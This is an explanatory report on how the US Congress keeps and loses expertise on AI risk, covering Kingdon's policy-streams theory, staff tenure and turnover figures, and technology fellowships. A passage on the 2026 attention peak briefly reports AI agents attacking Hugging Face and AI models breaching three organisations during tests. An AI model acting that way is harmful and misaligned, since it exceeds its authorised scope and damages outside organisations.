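# Legislative staff, technology fellows and policy entrepreneurs as holders of expertise on AI risk

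## How a legislature keeps and loses knowledge of a risk

Legislative expertise on AI risk is the knowledge that lawmakers, their aides and their advisers can draw on when they write rules about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Those dangers range from people using AI in cyberattacks to AI systems acting outside their developers' control. Legislators are mostly generalists who vote on many unrelated subjects, so other people hold most of the detailed knowledge. In the US Congress, these people are mainly paid staff, many of whom do not stay long.

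The press, the public and legislators give a risk much attention in some periods (attention peaks) and less in the periods between them (attention troughs). A Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not passed by the end of it dies. The 119th Congress, for example, runs from January 2025 to January 2027. Even a moderately long trough can last until the bills from the previous peak have died and the aides who wrote them have left.

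A legislature needs institutional memory, meaning knowledge of an issue, its past bills and its experts that an office can still use after the people who acquired it have left. An office with one brilliant aide has expertise, but it has institutional memory only if the aide's successor can use the files, understand why the last bill failed, and know whom to call.

### Who does the expert work in Congress

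Personal office staff work for one member and lose their jobs when that member leaves. Job advertisements give a fair picture of their duties. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Staff* (2025) covers 1,377 advertisements from personal offices, drawn from more than 4,200 congressional job advertisements published over about ten years. The legislative assistant is the central policy post. In 144 advertisements for it, members commonly wanted someone to draft bills and amendments, write memos and floor statements, meet advocacy groups and follow one to nine issues. They typically asked for at most two years of relevant congressional experience. For more senior versions of the job, they also wanted someone who could prepare hearing questions and knew the assigned issues in detail. A House legislative director ranks above the assistants, briefs the member on all policy matters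 and often handles a set of issues too.

Job advertisements describe what members hope to get, which may differ from what aides actually do, and the Service cautions that its sample may not be representative. Even so, an aide who handles AI alongside eight other subjects cannot give it much of the week. A House member also cannot simply hire more people. Pontius and Bullock (2003), in *Congressional Staff*, put the limit at 18 full-time and four part-time employees, and about a third of all personal staff worked in the district or home state at that time.

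The majority and the minority on a committee each hire their own specialist staff. Pontius and Bullock list a longer and more powerful set of tasks for these staff. Committee staff brief members on the subjects within the committee's remit, plan its agenda, organise hearings, and draft and analyse bills. They sit beside members when the committee amends a bill, when the full chamber debates it and when the two chambers negotiate a common text. They also monitor how agencies carry out existing laws, and keep in touch with officials, interest groups and their counterparts in the other chamber. Of everyone on the congressional payroll, they are probably the best placed to combine knowledge of a subject with the means to move a bill. When a chamber changes hands, however, the old majority's staff lose control of the agenda and usually many of their posts.

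Support agencies are nonpartisan and serve Congress as a whole, so most of their staff stay when party control changes. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service (CRS) explain issues, compare options and brief members and aides, but do not recommend a position. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes and assesses technologies. Neither agency can introduce a bill or lobby for one. Nonpartisan lawyers in each chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel turn aides' outlines into statutory language.

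A placement fellowship selects specialists from outside and places them in a government or legislative office for a fixed term, often at a nonprofit's expense. Fellows do much the same work as aides, such as drafting, preparing questions and briefing the member, but they have specialist training. A small office can gain a machine-learning engineer this way, though it loses that person at the end of the term unless someone funds a salary.

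### Kingdon's account of how a proposal becomes law

The standard explanation of why this knowledge must exist in advance comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon thought that policymaking mostly doesn't follow the textbook order, in which officials notice a problem, experts work out the options, and politicians choose the best one. He drew on the older "garbage can" model of organisations, in which people have favourite solutions and look for problems to attach them to. His own version, the multiple streams framework, has three largely independent processes.

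In the problem stream, conditions compete for the attention of policymakers, who can take up only a few. An indicator may worsen, people may complain about an existing programme, or the issue may become impossible to ignore after a sudden harmful event, which political scientists call a focusing event. The attention such an event brings has little to do with the problem's objective severity and can shift elsewhere as quickly as it came.

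Proposals in the policy stream develop slowly. Kingdon described a community of specialists, including congressional staffers, who try out ideas over lunch, in papers, at hearings and in draft bills. He called this process "softening up" in passages reproduced on the University of Utah's teaching page *Garbage Can*. Someone proposes an idea, others object, and the drafter amends it and proposes it again, often for years. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) says that to survive, an idea must be technically workable, fit the specialists' values, have a tolerable cost, be acceptable to the public or the part of it that counts, and have a reasonable chance of support from elected politicians.

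In the politics stream, an election, a new administration, a shift in the national mood or an interest-group campaign can give politicians a motive to act on something they ignored a year earlier.

A policy window is the short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide, so that a law can pass. A summary of Kingdon in the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, lists several ways a window can close: the problem seems to have gone away, the crisis passes, key people change jobs, or nobody can agree on a single proposal. Someone has to bring the problem, proposal and politics together before then. Kingdon calls this person a policy entrepreneur, someone who invests time, reputation or money in a proposal and waits for the chance to get it adopted. *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?* (Mintrom, 2019) quotes the original definition,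 which includes people inside or outside government, elected or appointed, in interest groups or research organisations. Both a committee lawyer and a lobbyist can therefore be policy entrepreneurs.

### Why somebody must work through the quiet years

Political attention can arrive in a day and fade within months, while a serious proposal takes years to develop. Kingdon writes that by the time a policy window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch."

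A hypothetical bill requiring developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to report serious incidents to a federal agency would have to define "serious" and "incident". Company lawyers would object that reports could expose trade secrets, and the agency would want money and staff to read them. Two committees may both claim the bill. Each objection would require a round of redrafting. An aide who did this work while attention to AI risk was low can hand over a text within days of an accident, while an aide who starts after the accident must do the same work as the member's interest fades.

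Readiness may even help to create attention. Policymakers do not like to dwell on problems they cannot solve, and Cairney and Zahariadis note that a rise in attention may last only when policymakers know a solution exists. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, reports the political scientist Thomas Birkland's finding that focusing events do not automatically open policy windows, and that much depends on whether groups were ready to mobilise before the event. Signé also cites a 2024 study by Daniel Schiff of social media and the congressional agenda, which found that public attention to AI preceded policymakers' attention on economic issues but not on ethical ones. Loud public alarm about AI risk may therefore not reach the agenda unless somebody in or near Congress translates it for policymakers.

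Kingdon based his account on US federal politics, and it fits some other settings less well. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, collects the exceptions. Legislators can import a solution that another government has already worked out, so their own legislature need not have held the proposal beforehand. In a small enough government, one person can frame the problem, write the solution and secure political support. Some windows of opportunity are also predictable, so an entrepreneur can plan for them. A Canadian study found that elections were the most frequent source of windows. Politicians under pressure sometimes adopt a vague commitment with no worked-out policy behind it. Cairney's example is British policy on preventing social problems early, which drew wide enthusiasm but proved too vague to carry out simply.

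A proposal that reaches the agenda must still be adopted. Signé describes a later refinement of the theory that splits the policy window in two. In the agenda window, somebody links a problem to a proposal, while in the decision window, somebody must find the votes, get past those with a veto and bargain with party leaders. These tasks require different skills, which different people may have.

The evidence for the multiple streams framework is weaker than its popularity suggests. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) found 3,459 English-language journal articles that cited the framework between 2014 and 2022, but only 334 whose abstracts said they applied it. It also repeats the complaint that scholars use Kingdon's terms without adopting his definitions. Few studies examine policy entrepreneurs who fail. *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*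 (Petridou, Sparf and colleagues, 2024) singles out one article, on a British minister in the 1980s, as a rare example. A ready proposal may well be close to necessary for a good law, but there is little evidence on how many ready proposals waited twenty years for a policy window that never opened.

### What can be carried over, and how it is lost

"Expertise" covers at least four things, which different people hold and which disappear in different ways, so the word is too coarse for tracking what survives a trough.

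Technical understanding of AI means knowing how the systems work, how developers test them and what can go wrong. A legislature loses it when the person who has it leaves without having taught someone else. The knowledge of people who stay also goes out of date. An aide who learned about AI from the chatbots of 2023 and then moved on to other issues would have missed much of what matters about agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Staying current takes continual study, which is hard to justify to a busy member when nobody is asking about AI.

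Procedural skill is knowing how to get a bill passed, including which committee will claim it, which larger bill could carry it, and when to concede. An office loses this skill when experienced aides leave, and a party that loses its majority loses much of the benefit even if its aides stay. The skill is not specific to AI, and a lawyer who has spent ten years on banking bills can move an AI bill, so this is probably the easiest loss to repair. Procedural skill and policy ideas can also come from different people. In Mintrom's account of the campaign for school choice in Minnesota, outsiders who had developed the ideas worked with veteran legislators who knew every detail of parliamentary procedure.

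Relationships are harder to replace because they depend on both people. A committee specialist may know which engineer at a company will answer frankly and which aide in the other party can keep a confidence. A relationship may end when either person changes jobs, and a handover memo can pass on contact details but not trust. Often, though, an aide who leaves for a company or an advocacy group keeps these contacts and adds the old office to them.

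Draft text is the most durable of the four. Bills are public, committee clerks archive the records of hearings, and a member can reintroduce an old bill in a new Congress. A bill that has not been enacted expires when the Congress ends, and it loses its political support when the sponsor retires and no colleague takes it up. The text can also survive after people have forgotten the reasons for it. A clause that looks clumsy may be part of a bargain with a hostile committee, and a new aide who tidies it up may reopen a dispute that took a year to settle. Definitions also become outdated, especially those based on the computing power or typical uses of AI models in the year of drafting.

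### The peaks so far

Attention to AI risk has peaked twice in recent years, judging by events rather than headline counts. The first peak followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate subcommittee that May, and in November the British government held an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The mood had turned by February 2025, when Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

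The next peak came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI traced an attack of 11–13 July on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to a swarm of its own agents (OpenAI, 2026: *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*). At the end of July, the rival developer Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026: *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). By September, Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI (Axios, 2026: *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*).

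The two peaks are about three years apart. Every bill from 2023 that had not passed expired when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, and a bill filed in July 2026 had less than six months before the 119th Congress would end too.

### The questions for each case

A trough of that length is a usable test of institutional memory. The first question about each legislature, agency or programme is which of its understanding, skill, contacts and text survived.

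It also matters who keeps the knowledge while a risk is getting little attention, because they will have considerable influence over what goes into the bill. Knowledge that a committee has lost may survive in a company's lobbying office or an advocacy group, where members can still get it, but on the holder's terms. Signé cites recent work that describes large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs", able to promote problems, solutions and political support at the same time. Petridou and colleagues warn more generally that an entrepreneur's aims may diverge from the public good.

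## Congressional staff: how long they stay and what leaves with them

The AI debates of 2023 and 2026 are roughly three years apart, longer than most congressional aides hold one job. The best evidence on tenure comes from pay records. The Congressional Research Service's *Staff Tenure in Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2006-2016* (2016) uses the House's published quarterly spending statements. It covers everyone on the payroll of a member's office on 31 March of each year, except those with less than a week in the post, and measures how long each person had held their current job title without a break. *Staff Tenure in Selected Positions in Senators' Offices, 2006-2016* (Petersen and Eckman, 2016) does the same for senators' personal offices.

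Each office chooses its own job titles, and the pay data for the two chambers contained 13,271 of them. Analysts sorted 1,884 of these into 33 categories. The "legislative assistant" category covers 78 titles, so two people in it may do rather different work.

The median House legislative assistant, the aide who would usually handle AI along with several other issues, had been in the post for 1.2 years. The median was 0.8 years for legislative correspondents, junior aides who mostly answer constituents' letters, and 1.7 years for legislative directors. Senate offices kept their policy aides slightly longer, and committees kept their subject specialists, called professional staff members, longer still. *Staff Tenure in Selected Positions in Senate Committees, 2006-2016* (Petersen and Eckman, 2016) gives a median of 2.3 years for these specialists, compared with 2.0 years on House committees.

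These numbers are a decade old, but they were fairly stable over the period studied. The median changed by less than six months for 13 of the 16 House job titles, including all the legislative ones.

### What three years does to a group of aides

If the holders of a post leave at a constant rate and half are gone after two years, the share still there after t years is 0.5^(t/2). After three years it is 0.5^1.5, or about 35%.

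The same formula works for any post if the 2 in the exponent is replaced by that post's half-life, the time in which half its holders leave. The published medians can serve as half-lives if the departure rate is constant and the number of posts is stable. They measure how long people had served on the day of the count, but under those conditions the median time served equals the median time people eventually stay.

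| Post | Median years in post, 2006–2016 | Share still in post after three years, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative correspondent, House | 0.8 | 7% |
| Legislative assistant, House | 1.2 | 18% |
| Legislative director, House | 1.7 | 29% |
| Chief of staff, House | 2.8 | 48% |
| Legislative correspondent, Senate | 1.0 | 13% |
| Legislative assistant, Senate | 1.5 | 25% |
| Legislative director, Senate | 2.1 | 37% |
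| Chief of staff, Senate | 2.5 | 44% |
| Counsel, Senate committee | 1.6 | 27% |
| Professional staff member, Senate committee | 2.3 | 40% |

The chief of staff, who manages the office, is the most likely to stay, but most of the aides who write the memos and talk to the experts leave. A member who worked on AI in 2023 and returns to it in 2026 will therefore usually have a different legislative assistant.

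When several offices work on the same bill, it is more likely that at least one aide who knows it will stay. If three House offices each had one legislative assistant on an AI bill in 2023, and those aides left independently of one another, the chance that at least one was still in the job three years later would be about 44%. With six offices it would be about 69%.

The Senate figures provide a direct check on the constant-rate assumption, because anyone with three or more years in a post in March 2015 must already have held it in March 2012. Senators' offices had 373 legislative assistants in March 2012. Of the 256 whom Petersen and Eckman count in March 2015, about 63 had served at least three years. That is 17% of the 2012 group, while the formula predicts 25%. Part of the shortfall may be because the number of people with this title fell by almost a third in those three years. The formula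 is much more accurate for Senate legislative directors, of whom 36% remained, compared with a predicted 37%.

The formula also spreads departures evenly over time, whereas real ones bunch around elections. In March 2011, a few months after an election, 42% of Senate legislative directors had been in post for less than a year. The figure was 18% in 2012, 36% in 2013 and 14% in 2014. The number of new Congresses that begin within the three years therefore matters. Among Senate legislative directors, 36% lasted from March 2012 to March 2015, when two new Congresses began, and 46% lasted from March 2013 to March 2016, when only one did. House legislative directors show no such difference (26% and 24%), so this is only a tendency. For AI, it may mean that a smaller share of the aides in post in mid-2024 will last until mid-2027, with two new Congresses to get through, than of those in post in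 mid-2023 until mid-2026, who had only one.

Finally, a single departure rate understates the number of long-serving staff. If professional staff on Senate committees left at a constant rate, with a half-life of 2.3 years, only about 5% would have ten or more years in post. Petersen and Eckman found an average of 12% between 2012 and 2016. These committees had a stable core of staff, while others left much sooner. When a member of that core handles an issue, expertise on it is likely to last far longer than the median tenure suggests, though whether AI is assigned to such a person is largely luck.

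### Leaving a post and leaving Congress

All of this concerns position tenure, the time someone has held one job title. Career tenure, the total time a person has worked in the legislature, is longer because each promotion restarts the count for position tenure. For example, an aide might join a House office as a legislative correspondent in early 2023, become a legislative assistant at the end of that year and become legislative director in early 2025. In March 2026, pay records would show about a year in the position, although the aide had worked in the same office since the first peak of attention to AI. The count also restarts when someone leaves and later returns. The Congressional Research Service acknowledges both problems and gives no figure for career length.

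Pay records can also overstate how long an aide works on AI, since an aide can keep the same title for four years but hand the AI portfolio to a colleague after one.

Fong, Lowande and Rauh (2023), in *Expertise Acquisition in Congress*, come closer to measuring careers, using House and Senate pay records to follow individuals from one office to another. In the median office of a re-elected member, 68.0% of the election-year staff still worked anywhere in Congress at the end of the following year. The figure was 39.1% if the member had retired and 30.0% if the member had lost.

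Members who lose may differ from members who win in other ways, so the researchers also looked at close races in 2014, 2016 and 2018, where the incumbent received 45% to 55% of the vote. Aides to the narrow losers had about 56% higher odds of leaving Congress in the following year than aides to the narrow winners. The two groups did not clearly differ in the election year itself, which suggests that few aides in close races leave early as a precaution.

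Even in the winners' offices, nearly a third of staff left Congress altogether in less than two years, so promotion explains only part of the short tenures in the table.

### Turnover in 2025 and the loss of junior posts

More recent data come from LegiStorm (2026), which sells information about Congress and supplied the pay records for the tenure reports. It found nearly 75% more staff turnover in Republican House offices than in Democratic ones in 2025, and 78 of the 100 members with the highest turnover were Republicans. LegiStorm attributes much of the difference to moves into the executive branch after Donald Trump's election. Its index weights each departure by salary, so scores can be compared with each other but are not percentages of staff. The average was 0.72 in the House and 0.29 in the Senate.

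This makes the insurance calculation above too optimistic, because it assumed that aides leave independently. If a new president hires from Republican offices, three that are working on the same AI bill could all lose their aides within months. Co-sponsors from both parties would spread the risk better, as would a partner in the Senate.

By 13 January 2026, 47 House members (26 Republicans and 21 Democrats) had said they would not seek re-election that year, according to LegiStorm. If the pattern Fong and colleagues found for retiring members holds, about six in ten of these members' aides will have left Congress by the end of 2027. The share may be lower, because several of the members are running for the Senate and could take staff with them. Still, an AI bill that one of these offices drafted after the incidents of summer 2026 will need a new sponsor and probably someone new to explain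 it.

The supply of replacements is also changing. In *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, Awan analysed House payrolls from 2016 to 2025. He is a former House official who now runs HillClimbers, a company that sorts these records into comparable job categories. The number of staff assistants, legislative correspondents and legislative aides in House offices fell by roughly 16%, from about 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025. House offices employed more than 5,750 interns over the course of 2025. There was about one intern for every ten staff members in 2020, and two for every ten by 2025. Interns and other temporary workers made up about 19% of the workforce, compared with 21% for legislative staff.

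Some of the growth in interns may be an artefact of the records. Payrolls list only people who are paid, and in 2019 Congress created a fund for paying interns in members' offices, so some of the new names may be interns who would previously have worked unpaid. This does not explain the fall in permanent junior posts, which began before the fund existed. The Congressional Research Service counted 894 staff assistants in House members' offices in 2006 and 628 in 2016, although changes of title could account for some of that fall.

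Offices often promote legislative correspondents to legislative assistant. A correspondent who has spent a year answering letters about AI already knows the member's position and the main objections to it. An intern may do similar work for a term, but Awan finds that only 13% of House interns since 2009 have stayed or returned. If offices have fewer correspondents to promote, they will have to recruit more of their policy aides from outside, and those recruits won't know the office's earlier work. Placement fellowships can fill some of these gaps if the fellows stay.

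### Who has a reason to learn

Short tenure also affects whether aides acquire expertise in the first place. Fong and colleagues mainly asked when congressional staff will make the effort to become experts. They borrowed the economist Gary Becker's distinction between general and firm-specific skills. General skills, such as typing or management, are useful to many employers, so a worker will pay to learn them and can then demand higher wages or leave. Firm-specific skills are useful mainly to the present employer, who therefore has to bear some of the cost of training.

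The researchers treated Congress as a single firm for this purpose and tested the theory on one skill, overseeing the executive branch. Three nonprofits, the Project on Government Oversight, the Levin Center and the Lugar Center, run free, voluntary training in it. Monthly seminars last about an hour and cover subjects such as dealing with whistleblowers. Two-day bootcamps, about 12 hours in all, cover planning investigations and questioning witnesses. Each bootcamp takes 18 to 32 people and may attract over 100 applicants. The researchers matched applications and attendance from 2011 to 2021 with the pay records.

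The theory predicts that an aide who may soon be out of work will want more general training than usual, because it helps in finding a job elsewhere, and less firm-specific training. To see which kind of skill the sessions taught, the researchers compared attendance in each member's final term with attendance in the same member's earlier terms, adjusting for each session's popularity. The average office sent 0.025 aides to a session, and offices sent 0.015 fewer in a member's final term. This large drop suggests that the skill was firm-specific.

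Training sessions drew more House aides when the House was on a break, which suggests that offices give up staff time when aides attend. In at least two cases, a chief of staff stopped an aide from attending. Aides who took the training stayed in Congress longer than those who did not. Job insecurity was less of a deterrent to training when the aides' own party held the presidency. The researchers attribute this to jobs in the executive branch, where agencies can use people who know how Congress investigates them.

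Some of these findings may have other explanations. Members about to leave may lose interest in oversight, and comparing members with their earlier selves does not rule that out. The aides who sign up for training may already plan long careers in Congress, in which case the training did not cause them to stay. When the researchers compared senators facing re-election with other senators, they found an effect of similar size but could not distinguish it from zero.

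Technical understanding of AI looks much more general than oversight skill, since AI companies, lobbying firms, think tanks and federal agencies can all use someone who can explain to a legislator how developers test a model. If so, aides would probably be fairly willing to learn about AI in their own time, and Congress would probably have trouble keeping them once they had. Aides whose boss is about to retire would probably be especially keen to learn, and attendance lists from AI courses for congressional staff could show whether they are.

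The history of a particular AI bill is much closer to firm-specific knowledge. Few employers outside Washington care why a committee objected to one definition in 2024. An aide who expects to leave within a year has little reason to study that history, and even less to write it down for a successor. The theory therefore suggests that training staff, on its own, will do more for technical knowledge than for institutional memory. Members would have to give aides time to keep records or reward them for it, and members who expect to leave Congress themselves have little reason to do either.

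### Pay and the move to lobbying

Low pay is the usual explanation for why aides leave. LegiStorm puts the median salary in 2025 at $70,882 in the House and $80,215 in the Senate, before any fourth-quarter bonuses. Medians varied widely by job, from $53,986 for House staff assistants to $160,970 for Senate legislative directors and $177,430 for House chiefs of staff.

Pay has improved for the lowest-paid congressional aides. Roll Call's *Can knowledge be power?* cites a report by the nonprofit Issue One, which found that 13% of aides earned less than a living wage in 2020 and 4.6% in 2023. Between those years, Speaker Nancy Pelosi set a minimum House salary of $45,000. But Michael Beckel, who co-wrote the report, told Roll Call that there are still "huge financial incentives" to leave for the private sector. A salary floor does little to keep the aides whose departure hurts an office most,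 such as one with five years' experience and an offer from a lobbying firm.

It is hard to tell how much of the turnover is due to pay. The tenure reports show that people in lower-paid posts leave them sooner, but those are also the entry-level posts, which people leave when they are promoted.

Moves into lobbying are the best-documented departures from Congress. LegiStorm counted a record 866 members and staff who made this move in 2025, 60% more than in 2024. The previous high was 777 in 2007, just before a new ethics law made such moves harder. The 2025 total included 440 Republicans and 384 Democrats. Pay alone cannot explain the increase, since congressional salaries were roughly flat between the two years. LegiStorm notes that moves usually slow down in a presidential election year and pick up the year after, so some of the 2025 moves had probably been delayed from 2024. The count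 covers every policy issue, and AI specialists may be a tiny part of it.

### Does the expertise disappear?

An aide who learned about AI in one congressional office may use that knowledge in another, or at an agency or a think tank, so the country as a whole may be no worse informed after the aide leaves. Turnover figures are too pessimistic because they count all of these moves as losses.

Some knowledge stays in Congress when a member is defeated. Every aide to that member loses the job, but in the election data, 30% of aides in the median office were working elsewhere in Congress a year later. Some of the Republican aides who left in 2025 are now in the executive branch, where someone who helped draft an AI bill might later help administer it. Aides whose committee changes hands sometimes wait outside government until their party wins again. LegiStorm also counted 125 lobbyists who went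 to work in Congress in 2025, and some of them will have brought detailed knowledge of an industry. But about seven people left Congress to lobby for every lobbyist who joined.

The old office benefits from any of this only if the former aide is willing to help and the successor knows whom to ask. This works well enough when the two are friends or the aide has only moved to a nearby office, but less well when the aide now lobbies for an AI company.

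When a staffer leaves, Washington therefore loses less expertise than the office does. A member who takes up an AI bill again after three years can probably find someone who remembers the last attempt. That person may now work for another member or be on the other side of the negotiation, and the turnover data do not show which.

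## TechCongress and the AAAS fellowships: how many technologists stay

Few congressional offices employed a technologist when public interest in AI took off. In 2015 only seven of about 3,500 congressional staffers had formal technical training, according to a FedScoop article that TechCongress reproduces on its website. TechCongress is a nonprofit that pays engineers, computer scientists and other technologists to work in congressional offices for about a year. Travis Moore founded it after six years as an aide to a House Democrat. In Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes*, Moore said he had struggled to find experts when technical questions came up. He modeled the program on a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation fellowship for medical professionals.

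Moore originally meant fellows to spend a year on hard problems and then return to industry, but he changed his mind after the first few classes. In Siegel Family Endowment's *Building Dynamic and Diverse Tech Capacity in Congress* (2023), a case study by one of his funders, he estimates that a fellow who produces one unit of work in the first year will produce three in the second, nine in the third and 27 in the fourth. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but if it is roughly right, someone who leaves after one year does a fortieth of the work they would have done in four. TechCongress now treats the fellowship as a route into permanent congressional jobs.

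### How a fellowship works

Early-career applicants to TechCongress need two to six years of experience, and mid-career applicants need at least eight. They submit two essays, a technology policy memo and a CV without their name on it. According to TechCongress' *Selection Timeline*, a panel scores applicants on motivation, qualifications and the ability to explain technical ideas to lay people. The best candidates then have a 20-minute interview and a 45-minute one, and TechCongress checks references before making offers.

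Fellows spend their first three weeks in training, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. They learn about floor procedure, committee jurisdiction, memo writing and investigations, and visit universities, companies and advocacy groups. They spend the next three weeks meeting congressional offices, with introductions from TechCongress, and choosing where to work.

The early-career fellows who start in January 2027 will finish in October, or in mid-November if they take a short extension. After six weeks of training and interviews, they will have about eight and a half months in the office. The 120th Congress also starts that January and will have more than a year left when they leave, so someone else will have to take over work on any bill they help to draft.

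Fellows bring an office technical understanding and contacts, but most do not draft bills. In *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, Shorr (2018) asked ten fellows which legislative tools they had used. Seven had worked on letters to agencies or companies, six had staffed hearings, five had taken part in meetings with outside groups, and only two had worked on bills. Fellows and supervisors both found the meetings especially useful, because a technologist can tell when a visiting lobbyist's technical claims are wrong.

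Halfway through the term, TechCongress gathers the class to discuss the job search. A career coach later helps with CVs and interviews, and alumni share job openings.

### 27% and two-thirds

In December 2025, TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* reported that 35 of the 130 fellows placed, or 27%, had become full-time congressional staff. Roll Call reported a few months later that two-thirds of fellows move into public service and nonprofit organisations.

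The two figures are compatible because they cover different destinations. TechCongress says that about a third of its fellows stay in government, either in Congress or the executive branch, a third go to civil society groups or think tanks, and a third return to industry in jobs with more policy work. The two-thirds figure in Roll Call combines the government and nonprofit thirds. If the government third refers to first jobs after the fellowship, it would be about 43 people, of whom 35 went to Congress and about eight to the executive branch.

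TechCongress words this less carefully in a profile on a jobs site, where it claims that over two-thirds of fellows stay in "the public sector". Most readers would take the phrase to mean government, but the government share is half the claimed figure in TechCongress's own breakdown.

It is also unclear whether 35 people were still working in Congress. TechCongress reached that number by adding the five people hired in 2025 to 30 earlier hires, without subtracting anyone who had left. Its description of the 35 as alumni "serving as staffers" nonetheless sounds like a current headcount.

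Earlier counts do not show whether the December total covers everyone ever hired or only current staff. Siegel Family Endowment put the current number of staff technologists at just under 30 in autumn 2023, and TechCongress gave 30 in mid-2025. If both were running totals, Congress hired almost no fellows in between, which is hard to believe given that it then hired five of the 14 fellows in the 2025 class. If both were headcounts, new hires had roughly replaced the people who left, and the December total is correct only if nobody left in the second half of 2025. The safest reading is that about 35 fellows have at some point taken a permanent job in Congress, and that fewer than 35 hold one now.

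General staff turnover gives an estimate of how many of the 35 technologists were still working in Congress in December 2025. Fong and colleagues followed aides to re-elected members and found that 32% left every two years. If the technologists left at about the same rate, and Congress hired them evenly between the dates of the published counts, about 20 would have remained. Technologists might leave faster than other aides because companies will pay them more, or more slowly because TechCongress looks for people who want to work in policy.

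| Where former fellows work | Share of TechCongress fellows | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, at any time since the fellowship | 27% | TechCongress count, December 2025 |
| Congress, still there in December 2025 | Perhaps 15% | Estimate from general staff turnover |
| Any branch of government | About a third | TechCongress |
| Government or a nonprofit | About two-thirds | TechCongress and Roll Call |
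| Policy work of any kind, including for companies | Nearly all | TechCongress's three thirds combined |

A funding applicant could report any of the five rows as "retention". The second matters most for institutional memory in Congress, but it is the only one TechCongress does not publish.

### Growth since 2018

The share of TechCongress fellows whom Congress hires has risen. FedScoop's *Tech fellows provide value for members of Congress* reported in 2018 that two of the first 13 had become permanent staff. TechCongress had placed 65 fellows by 2022, when the Knight Foundation gave it $2.5 million. One trade publication covering the grant reported that 15 fellows had been hired, and another reported about 20.

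Under the Knight grant, TechCongress was to place up to 120 more technologists by 2026. About 40 of them would get permanent jobs, bringing the total in important offices to 60. Moore chose 60 because he thought it would be enough for a technologist to be present whenever Congress discussed policy. By December 2025 TechCongress had placed roughly 60 more fellows, and Congress had hired 15 to 20 more. That is between a quarter and a third of the new fellows, not far below the rate TechCongress wanted. TechCongress fell short mainly in the number of placements. The plan was based on 24 fellows a year, but the 2025 class had 14 and the 2026 class has 15.

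### What makes an office hire

Shorr's evaluation is the closest thing to an outside check on the programme. He interviewed ten fellows from the first three classes and seven of the senior aides who supervised them (four Democrats and three Republicans). Five of the fellows were about three months into their first year. Shorr writes that the evaluation "did not focus on judging performance", and he put suggestions about TechCongress's own operations in a separate confidential report.

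Seven of the ten decisions to host a fellow were based mainly on the member's committee assignments. For example, a senator on the committee that oversees telecommunications needs help with that subject. That need is a reason to accept a free specialist, but not necessarily to pay for one. By then, only Senators Ron Wyden and Brian Schatz had kept their fellows as permanent staff.

One supervisor, a congressional aide, said that politicians follow the news, so Congress will hire more technologists when the press covers technology more. If so, fellows may not preserve expertise well between peaks of attention, because demand for them would be weakest when an office most needs someone to keep the work going. The 2025 class is some evidence against this, since Congress hired more than a third of its fellows when AI risk was out of favour. But the AI industry was still constantly in the news,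 and the new hires' portfolios include export controls, data centres and government procurement.

Shorr also found that fellows became useful quickly. Several took on real responsibility within two months, and one covered for a departed colleague until the office found a replacement. But when asked about longer terms, interviewees said fellows became fully effective after about a year, when most of them leave.

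### Three fellows who worked on AI

Ilona Bodnar spent her 2025 fellowship with the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. The committee then hired her as a technical policy advisor to continue working on AI, quantum computing, technology procurement and cybersecurity. TechCongress wants fellows to stay on in this way, and people tend to stay longer in committee jobs than in members' offices.

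Joel Burke worked at an AI start-up before joining Representative August Pfluger's office as a fellow in January 2022. He later worked for Senator Mike Rounds during the first peak of attention to AI. There he contributed to the AI Insight Forums, closed meetings that senators held in late 2023, and to amendments to the annual defence bill. He left the Senate before the second peak, and by July 2024 he was working on AI policy for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.

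Victoria Houed hoped to work on consumer protection and ended up in the office of Speaker Nancy Pelosi, where she worked on broadband and helped write a report on competition in digital markets. She left Congress for the Commerce Department to work on AI policy and strategy, and in 2025 helped start the Recoding America Fund, a nonprofit that aims to make government more effective. Roll Call also reports that she has written a curriculum on policy entrepreneurship in Congress for other technologists, so Congress may still benefit from what she learned there.

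The other four fellows hired in 2025 went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and to the offices of Senator Cynthia Lummis and Representatives Jan Schakowsky and John McGuire. Of all five, only Bodnar and Connor Sandagata, who works for Lummis, have AI listed by name in their portfolios. Lummis and Schakowsky have said they will not seek re-election in 2026, so two of the five will need new jobs about a year after they were hired.

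### The older science fellowships

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress since 1973, when it started with seven. According to AAAS's *Program History*, the 2024–25 class had 281 fellows across Congress, the executive branch and the courts. Other scientific societies sponsor some of the congressional fellows. Johnson (2023) describes a process much like TechCongress's, with two weeks of orientation, interviews on Capitol Hill and a year in the chosen office, usually from September.

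The first peak of attention to AI also prompted AAAS to create a special group for AI, originally called a Rapid Response Cohort. One member, the neuroscientist Dan Turner-Evans, was due to join the majority staff of a Senate appropriations subcommittee on 30 September 2024, according to UC Santa Cruz. Republicans won the Senate that November, so the Democratic aides he was joining moved into the minority about three months into his year. The group has continued, becoming the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI for 2026–27, according to Vanderbilt School of Medicine (2025), and scientists can now apply to it directly.

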